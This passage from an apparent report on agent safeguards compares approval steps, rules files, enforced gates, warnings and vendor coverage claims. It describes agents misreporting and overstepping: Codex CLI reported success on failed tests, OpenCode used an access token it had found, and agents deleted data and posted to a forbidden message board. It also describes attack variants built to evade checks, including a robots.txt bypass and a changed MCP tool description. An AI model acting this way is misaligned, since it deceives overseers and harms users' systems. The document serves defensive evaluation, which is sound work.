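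The columns of the table have the same problem. Approval had 27 sessions per model, while tool-layer checks had about 48. At three sessions per set-up, those 27 sessions cover only nine set-ups. The zeros for approval and data-flow tracking may be partly due to easier cases. Even if the sessions were independent, 0 harmful sessions out of 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

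Instructions and labels worked about as well as other safeguards for three models, but Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still caused harm in more than a quarter of their sessions. With tool-layer checks, harm rates ranged only from 2% to 5%. This is what we would expect if a check outside the model depends less on how well the model follows instructions.

The simulated user approved only actions that the task called for. Fatigue did not affect it, and the agent could not persuade it to approve anything else. Real people do worse, as when Alexey Grigorev saw his agent announce `terraform destroy` and let it run the command. The result for approval is therefore close to a best case.

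Wang and colleagues also found that checks which matched the form of an action held up less well when the form changed.

### Approval of a name or of its content

One test compares two versions of a safeguard on the same incident, which avoids the problem of different rebuilds. In the original case, a tool changed after the user had approved it. The agent reached the tool through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The model reads a description that comes with each tool, so whoever controls the description can influence the agent.

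When the approval applied to the tool's name, 15 of 16 sessions ended in harm. The name had stayed the same, so the old approval still counted. In the other version, the approval applied to a hash of the tool's description, a short code computed from the text, and the software checked the hash at every call. The changed description no longer matched, and none of 16 sessions caused harm.

Both versions would count as "human approval" in a list of product features. The version keyed to the name relies on a remembered approval, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. But the hash protects only the description the user originally approved. If that description was malicious from the start and the user missed it, the hash will match every time.

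### The cost in completed tasks

Four of the five models finished a larger share of their tasks when a simulated user had to approve actions, but GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share.

| Model | Completed with approval | Completed without a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7/27 (26%) | 94/234 (40%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 17/27 (63%) | 143/250 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21/27 (78%) | 154/234 (66%) |
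| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21/27 (78%) | 120/234 (51%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22/27 (81%) | 134/234 (57%) |

An approval step is unlikely to make an agent better at its job. It is more likely that the rebuilds with approval had easier tasks, since these figures also pool different rebuilds. If so, approval may have reduced GPT-5.6-luna's task completion by more than the table suggests. The researchers think the model either waited at the confirmation step or had a necessary action refused. It finished 18 of 27 tasks with data-flow tracking and 57 of 120 with tool-layer checks.

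How much requiring approval disrupts an agent's work thus depends heavily on how the model reacts to being asked to wait. A company would have to measure this with its own agent and tasks.

### Rules in prose and enforced limits

Many software teams keep a rules file in their code repository, a page of instructions for any agent that works there. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a 278-word rules file with a gate, a filter that blocks requests to forbidden addresses without using a language model. Dhuri published his hypotheses and analysis code before the test, and switched off the agents' own permission prompts.

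Three coding agents were tested with four temptations: a forbidden route around a refused request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction and a made-up software package. The gate covered the first three. With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary five times in 90 steps. All five attempts came from OpenCode, an agent running on a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked all five. Three attempts occurred without the rules file and two with it, too few to show whether the file helped.

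In another 45 runs, the agents had no gate and only a neutral file of the same length. Forbidden requests reached the test service in seven of these runs, although the service itself refused three of them.

An error in Dhuri's script left a serious gap in the experiment. At these three boundaries, the runs with the rules file and the runs without any file all took place behind the gate, so he could not measure what the file does there by itself. He calls the file "advice", which accurately describes how such files work, but his data don't establish how often agents ignore it. One result hints that the file mattered. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. In the five runs with it, no such token reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt.

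The gate's perfect record may also overstate how well it would work at a company. Dhuri built the test service and knew which routes to forbid, but a company has to work that out for its own systems.

The rules file unexpectedly made one agent, Codex CLI, worse at ordinary work. One line in the file required idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and another required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. The tasks didn't ask for such keys, but Codex CLI added them anyway. Its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported success although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Written rules can therefore interfere with ordinary work just as blocking an action can, and the interference is harder to notice because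 no log records a refusal.

ROGUE-AI's rebuild of the Hugging Face incident is a clearer case of a rule that failed. Wang and colleagues gave agents a task that half of them could not finish, because another agent held the key they needed. A configuration file mentioned a shared message board, and 11 of 35 agents without a key posted requests there. In separate runs, the researchers added a rule against messaging other agents, and 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. Those runs also included a sentence about scoring, so they don't show that the rule increased posting, but it didn't keep most of the agents off the board. The researchers recommend keeping shared services out of the sandbox.

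*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) reports figures on an enforced rule in daily use. It covers 74 of the author's own Claude Code sessions from September and October 2026, in which a script compared shell commands with forbidden patterns. The script blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete a folder and its contents, and all four attempts at a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. It also blocked a harmless edit to a document because the edit quoted a forbidden command. The counts don't show how many of the blocked commands would have done damage, or whether the six deletions that ran were safe.

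### Warnings that name the hazard and its consequence

A safeguard can also give the agent information when the agent needs it. For each of the five models, Wang and colleagues took 7 to 11 rebuilt incidents in which the model had caused harm in at least two of three sessions, and changed one thing at a time. The table gives the range across the models.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
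| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| A note with the relevant fact but not its consequence | 58–82% |
| A note with the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| The rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe way to do the task, which the task does not mention | 67–100% |
| A safe way to do the task, which the task names | 17–60% |

The full warning worked best for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions with it. The neutral note was the same length and had almost no effect, so the warning's effect came from its content. The rows on rules and safe methods cover only the rebuilds that had a rule or a safe method, so small differences between those rows and the others mean little.

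Some models took the harmful step even when they had information about the hazard. The researchers stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose its next step again under different edits to the session. In 53 sessions, the agent had not seen the hazard, and a warning at least halved the rate of harm. In 42 others, none of the edits halved it, not even a warning in the last tool output before the step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash account for 37 of those 42. A block would have stopped the step however the model responded to a warning.

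Somebody also has to know about a hazard before they can write a warning about it. In the Replit rebuild, the researchers had made the tests drop the production database, so they could warn about it in the note. Software with the same information could instead hold `make test` until the user agreed. A warning makes more sense where the information is uncertain or a hold would interrupt too much work, because a mistaken warning disrupts the user less than a mistaken block.

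## How to state coverage honestly

People who sell or run an action check usually want a single figure for its coverage, such as "90% of agent failures". Whoever chooses which failures go in the denominator can change that figure a great deal without changing the check.

### One registry, four ceilings

The Agent Incident Registry is useful here because it records separately who acted and whether anyone was harmed. Kumar and colleagues also distinguish generative AI systems from physical machines that run without generative AI. Action checks can examine only what an agent does, so they could cover at most the share of records in which the agent acted.

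| Set of records | Records | Agent acted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 487 | 380 | 78% |
| All records with realized harm | 184 | 124 | 67% |
| Generative systems | 441 | 336 | 76% |
| Generative systems with realized harm | 140 | 81 | 58% |

These percentages are upper limits, not success rates, because an incident must also pass the rest of the test. Some of the 81 records in the bottom row will fail it, but the registry can't show how many because the agent's access to tools is unknown in every record.

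The ceiling on coverage is lower for real harm because the agent did not act in 60 of the 184 harmful records. That is 33%, compared with 16% of the other records, most of which are vulnerabilities and demonstrations. In 31 of the 60, a person acted on the AI system's output, and in the other 29 the system itself was the target.

Suppose a product would have stopped the harm in 60 of the 81 records in the bottom row. Its maker could truthfully report any of these figures:

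- 74% of harmful actions by generative agents (60 of 81)
- 43% of harmful incidents with generative systems (60 of 140)
- 33% of all harmful incidents in the registry (60 of 184)
- 12% of all records in the registry (60 of 487)

A buyer who read only "74% coverage" would probably assume something closer to the second or third claim.

The ceilings also depend on how the compilers labeled who acted in each record. The 78% in the top row falls to 65% if the agent acted in none of the 113 records they flagged as debatable, and rises to 88% if it acted in all of them. Each record has only one such label. If an agent reads a password file and a person then pastes the password into a public message, the compilers may have labeled the person as the one who acted, even though a check could have stopped the agent from reading the file.

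A catalogue's inclusion rule can determine the ceiling on coverage. Wang and colleagues admit only harmful tool calls to ROGUE-AI, so the agent acted in all 199 incidents and the ceiling is 100% by construction. This suits their purpose, which is to study why agents take harmful actions. But a vendor who presented coverage of ROGUE-AI as coverage of "agent failures" would be leaving out chatbots that only give false answers. Even in ROGUE-AI, a check limited to tool calls would miss the attacks that leaked data through an image in the agent's reply.

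Counting records also gives every event the same weight, whatever its size. If 90 incidents cost $1,000 each and ten cost $1 million each, a check that stops only the 90 small ones covers 90% of the incidents but less than 1% of the losses.

### Six claims behind the word "covers"

The numerator can be as unclear as the denominator, because people mean different things when they say that a product "covers" a failure. The claims below are ordered from easiest to hardest to support.

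| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A check could catch this failure in principle | A stated rule that passes the six questions of the test, with a source for each answer |
| The product has such a rule | The text of the rule, its date, the product version and whether the rule is on by default |
| The rule stops the recorded command | A replay of the command, together with a set of ordinary commands |
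| The rule prevents the harm when a model decides again | A rebuilt incident, run with and without the check, in which code determines whether harm occurred |
| The rule works on failures that came later | A rule frozen on a stated date and tested on every qualifying incident after that date |
| The check works in daily use | Counts of the calls it examined, blocked and wrongly blocked, and of the harm that got through |

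A rule that is off by default may do nothing for most users. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, a vendor's catalogue from August 2026, describes a Cursor user who lost everything on his computer when the agent worked without asking for approval. Cursor had settings that protect files from deletion, and people on its forum thought they would probably have prevented the loss. But the settings were off by default, and users in the thread only learned about them there. A vendor who counts such a setting as coverage should say that customers must turn it on.

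Replays can mislead in a similar way. In another of Adversa AI's cases, a developer asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and it ran a command to delete three folders and `~/`. The shell, the program that runs typed commands, replaces the tilde with the path of the user's home directory, so the command deleted the developer's documents, photos and stored passwords. A filter that searches commands for the full path of a home directory would not find that path in this one. A replay should therefore test the filter on the command exactly as the agent wrote it, and show whether the filter works out what the shell will turn it into.

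A test on rebuilt incidents should include other ways of doing the same damage. For 25 of the 62 rebuilds with a safeguard, Wang and colleagues wrote a variant designed to get around it. With tool-layer checks in place, the five models caused harm in 10% to 43% of sessions that used these variants, compared with 2% to 5% of sessions that didn't. The two sets of incidents differ, so the gap isn't an exact measure of how much the variants weakened the checks. One check relied on robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated programs should not visit. When the researchers put the data at an address not listed in the file, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions.

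Kumar and colleagues froze one version of the Agent Incident Registry on 5 September 2026 and publish later additions separately, which makes it fairly easy to test a vendor's rules on later incidents. The vendor could freeze its rules on the same date, then report the result for every qualifying event that occurred afterwards. The vendor would need to select events by when they occurred, because a record added in October may describe a failure from the previous year.

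If the check uses a language model, that model may also have learned about famous incidents in training. Wang and colleagues tested for this by showing three models the opening of each of the 108 rebuilds. The models named the right incident for only 12. This suggests that recognition was uncommon, though a model may have learned from an incident without being able to name it.

Evidence from daily use is the hardest to collect, because blocking a call prevents anyone from seeing what it would have done. Someone has to review the blocked calls and look for harm among the ones that went through. Suppose a check examines 50,000 calls and blocks 400. A reviewer finds that 12 of the blocked calls would have done damage and that three harmful calls got through. The check caught 12 of 15 harmful calls, or 80%, but it also blocked 388 legitimate ones, about 0.8% of ordinary work. A company that advertised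 "400 threats stopped" would be overstating the number of harmful calls it blocked by a factor of more than 30.

Anthropic, for example, gives a proper denominator for its incident count. It reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents that affected outside organisations. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate applies only to evaluations of this kind and to incidents that the review found.

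### Chance and missing evidence

A perfect score on a few incidents is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a tool stops 12 of 12 incidents, the number that Squidbrake replays on its website. A common way to show the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. When all n cases succeed, its lower end has a simple form:

lower bound = n ÷ (n + z²)

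For a 95% interval, z is 1.96 and z² is 3.84, so the lower bound is 12 ÷ (12 + 3.84), or about 76%. A tool that stops only 76% of such incidents would still stop all 12 about 4% of the time. To raise the lower bound to 95%, the tool would have to stop 73 out of 73 incidents.

This calculation assumes that the 12 incidents are a random sample of the failures the tool is supposed to stop. Vendors tend to choose famous incidents and may have written their rules with those incidents in mind. In that case, the interval has no clear meaning, and the true rate could be well below 76%.

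Incidents from the same source also resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Kumar and colleagues found that 24% of the 336 records in which a generative system acted involved realized harm, with a Wilson interval of 20% to 29%. When they resampled whole sources instead of single records, the interval widened to 15% to 38%.

Missing facts cause a different kind of uncertainty. In a hypothetical catalogue of 100 failures, 40 are addressable by an action check, 35 are not, and 25 are undetermined because the public accounts leave out something essential. Coverage is 40% if none of the 25 turns out to be addressable and 65% if all of them do, so an honest report gives both figures.

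Dropping the undetermined cases would give 40 out of 75, or 53%. This assumes that they are addressable as often as the other cases, which may well be false. A case can be undetermined because the company never published its logs, for example, and companies may be most reluctant to publish them when their own controls failed.

Only finding the missing facts would narrow the 40% to 65% range; a catalogue of 1,000 entries with the same proportions would have the same range. Kumar and colleagues report a similar kind of range for their own labels. They found realized harm in 33% of the 380 records in which the agent acted. They then assigned all of the debatable records to make that share as low as possible, which gave 27%, and as high as possible, which gave 42%.

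Failures that a check would only have partly prevented need a separate category. If a spending cap would have reduced a loss from $40,000 to $1,000, counting the failure as stopped hides the remaining loss, and counting it as missed hides the $39,000 the cap would have saved.

### Why catalogues can't show that safeguards work

A public catalogue can support little more than claims about coverage in principle. Measuring whether a safeguard works requires knowing where it was in use, what it blocked and what it missed. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources do not report how any control performed. The remaining 97 are not a fair sample, because safeguards that work seldom lead to a public report.

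In Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the code for whether a safeguard held is often "unknown", and Kumar and colleagues left control outcomes out of their statistical analysis because the sources contain too little information about them. The registry's public site could easily give readers a different impression, because it describes every record as coded for what the agent could touch and "whether a safeguard held".

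A catalogue can be used to choose which failures to test, but not to measure how often a control fails. If 50 of the 97 records described a failed control, that would not mean controls fail about half the time. Measuring a control requires rebuilt incidents or logs from systems that use it.

### Stating what a test leaves out

A good coverage statement also lists the kinds of failure that the evidence does not cover. Kumar and colleagues show how to do this in their audit of InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for prompt injection. The benchmark combines 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks to make 1,054 test cases, each with an attacker's instruction in the tool's response.

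They compared these cases with the registry's list of 12 "surfaces", the types of system in which failures occur. InjecAgent's cases correspond to three of them:

| Surface | Test cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants for company work | 434 | 41.2% |
| Browser agents | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agents | 186 | 17.6% |
| The other nine surfaces | 0 | 0% |

The surfaces not covered include agents' stored memory, multi-agent systems, consumer chatbots and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Matching InjecAgent's cases to surfaces is a matter of judgement, because InjecAgent runs them all in one general-purpose test program and the compilers had to decide what kind of product each tool resembles.

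The larger gap is that an attacker triggers all 1,054 InjecAgent cases, so a safeguard could get a perfect score and still do nothing about failures that have no attacker. The registry has 92 of those. The agent itself acted in 82 of them, and 77 of those 82 caused real harm. Those 77 make up 62% of all harmful records in which an agent acted, though that total includes physical machines.

InjecAgent was built to test prompt injection, so this is not a criticism of it, but it would be a mistake to present a score on it as evidence of protection against agent failures in general. Kumar and colleagues recommend that test designers list which surfaces, triggers and types of consequence their cases cover, and which are missing. They don't suggest that a benchmark should copy the registry's proportions, since those depend on what people chose to publish.

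Tests without an attacker need a different design. Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and how it recovers from errors. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether agents leak data when nobody is trying to make them. Their 12 tasks include customer support, running software systems and office work. They looked for five weaknesses, such as failing to recognise that data is sensitive, misjudging who the audience is, and using more data than the task requires. Twelve tasks can't represent all ordinary work, but running a safeguard on both these tasks and InjecAgent would test it against careless leaks as well as deliberate attacks.

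### Who does the counting

Companies that sell safeguards compile many of the catalogues, including Oso's register and Adversa AI's list, which ends with a pitch for Adversa's own control layer. This is partly because few others have a reason to pay for the work. These companies have relevant expertise, and their lists may be accurate. The risk is mostly in how they choose incidents and judge unclear cases, because each small decision can seem reasonable even when all of them favour the product.

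Kumar and colleagues say they have a conflict of interest in both collecting and labelling the records because their employer stands to gain from selling safeguards. They list Anaconda as their employer, but Enkrypt AI's domain hosts the registry, so readers checking for conflicts have two companies to consider. Disclosing the conflict doesn't remove it, but it helps that they publish the data and labelling rules for others to check, and that they rule out the uses that would most benefit a seller, including vendor rankings and estimates of how well controls work.

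According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access that includes running the models involved and analysing their training data. Few coverage claims justify that much effort. But a vendor could let an outsider who has not yet seen the product's rules choose the incidents and assign the verdicts, so that the vendor no longer makes most of the small decisions.

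### A vendor's 89%

Buyers often see coverage claims like the one in 15 Research Lab's *15RL Incident Report* (2026). The lab collected 214 incidents from August 2025 to January 2026 and compared them with a reference set of rules for SafeClaw, a product that checks agents' actions. The report concludes that "190 of 214 incidents would have been blocked at the action layer", or 89%.

The way the lab selected incidents favours this result. It included only agents "deployed without adequate action-gating controls", which leaves out incidents where such a control existed and failed. The five categories all involve actions: unauthorized file access, data sent to outsiders, runaway costs, unintended shell commands and privilege escalation. There is no category for false statements. Some incidents come from the lab's exercises in attacking agents, but the report doesn't give their number.

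The 89% figure ranks low on the ladder of claims. The lab says that a check could have blocked the incidents in principle and that a set of rules exists. The report includes neither the rules nor a list of the incidents. The lab has anonymized the incident details and shares the full method only on request. A reader can't tell whether anyone replayed the recorded commands or just read the descriptions. The report also includes no test in which a model makes its decisions again, no incidents that happened after the rules were written, and no false alarm rate.

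SafeClaw blocks any action that nobody has explicitly permitted, according to Authensor's *What Is SafeClaw?* (2025), so false alarms matter especially here. The 89% means little without evidence that agents could still do their jobs. 15 Research Lab itself warns on another page that overly rigid allowlists lead engineers to disable the safety layer.

One of the lab's examples shows why outsiders need to see the rules. An agent reviewing code read `.env` files, which hold settings such as database passwords, and included the passwords in a summary sent to a Slack channel with 40 users. According to the report, restricting the agent to the repository's directory would have blocked this entirely. But developers usually keep `.env` files inside that directory, and if these were there, the rule would have allowed the read. A rule that blocks `.env` files by name, or one that searches outgoing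 messages for passwords, would fit this case better.

15 Research Lab's *15RL Case Studies* similarly claims that action-level rules would have blocked five more anonymous incidents. In one, an employee at a financial firm asked an agent for a summary for the external auditors, then forwarded it without reviewing it carefully. The summary contained merger discussions and pay data. A check could have kept the agent out of documents the employee had no right to see, but the account doesn't say whether she had that right, so "undetermined" would be a fairer verdict than "blocked". If she did, the fault was in including the material for that audience, and the lab's own lesson is that access rules should take account of who will receive the output.

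The doubts here are about which incidents the lab chose and how it judged them, and a Wilson interval addresses neither. For 190 out of 214, the interval runs from 84% to 92%, but that range covers only chance variation in a random sample.

The lab also has a closer connection to the product it recommends than its incident report mentions. 15 Research Lab calls itself "an independent research organization", and the report recommends SafeClaw, which Authensor makes. In his profile on a site for programmers, John Kearney says that he founded Authensor and also runs 15 Research Lab. Readers therefore shouldn't treat the lab's recommendation as an outside opinion. The connection doesn't make the 89% false, and the gaps in the evidence would matter just as much if a stranger had published it.

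Adversa AI also sells a safeguard, but it makes a narrower and more believable claim about its nine cases of deleted data, and readers can check it case by case. It says that turning approval prompts back on would have prevented some of the losses but "would not have prevented the harder half". To explain why, it cites one case in which the permission system was running but failed to detect how far a command would reach, and another in which a bug let Cursor run commands in its planning mode, which exists to prevent execution.

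However, Adversa AI doesn't show that its product would have stopped the nine incidents. It also says on its page that the product "fails open", meaning that actions go ahead if the product crashes. Fatmi's software refuses the action instead. Failing open lets developers keep working, but there is no protection while the check is down, so a coverage statement should specify whether actions go ahead or are refused when the check fails.

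### Narrow claims are still useful

A vendor might fairly reply that no young company can provide all of this evidence, and that buyers need some protection in the meantime. A claim with less than the strongest evidence can still be worth making, as long as the vendor says which level of evidence supports it.

Some of the most useful claims need no catalogue. "This agent's credential cannot write to the production database" is about one resource, and a customer can test it in a few minutes by trying to write something. "The wallet refuses any transfer above $1,000" is the same kind of claim. Neither includes the share of the world's agent failures it prevents, but a customer worried about exactly those events learns more from them than from a percentage. PocketOS would have gained more from a credential that could change only web addresses than from a product with 89% coverage of an unpublished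 list.

Coverage percentages help people decide how to divide a budget across many risks. If a company learns that action checks could address about half of the failures in a relevant catalogue, it has reason to buy them and equal reason to keep money for output checks and model testing. The percentage is useful for this only if the remaining failures are listed next to it.

### A coverage statement to copy

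The product and all the numbers in this example are invented, but the verdicts come from the catalogue of 100 failures above. Square brackets mark what the writer has to fill in.

> We examined the 100 most recent failures with realized harm in [catalogue, version, date], including those in which the agent did not act. [Name], who does not work for us, assigned the verdicts before seeing our rules. A check on the agent's actions could have caught 40 of these failures but not 35 others, and the public evidence was insufficient to classify the remaining 25. Coverage in principle is therefore 40% to 65%, which is not the share of failures our product prevents. Our product has rules for 31 of the 40, all on by default since [date]. We had the recorded command for 26 of these, and the rules stopped it in 24. We also tested eight rebuilt incidents, in which harm occurred in 14 of 24 sessions without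 the check and in 1 of 24 with it. We have not tested the rules on incidents that happened after we wrote them. In a replay of 20,000 ordinary calls from customers' logs, the rules held 160 (0.8%). We have not measured how much harm the product prevents in daily use. The check covers shell commands and database calls from the customer's own machines, and if it breaks down, the call does not run. It does not cover false statements to users, including false reports about the agent's own work; material that is harmful whoever receives it; harm that occurs when a person acts on the agent's advice; steps the agent should have taken but left out; tools that run on another company's servers; or harm from several agents together when each call is permitted. It also does not change the model's tendency to attempt harmful actions. We sell this product. The rules, the list of failures and the reason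 for each verdict are at [location].
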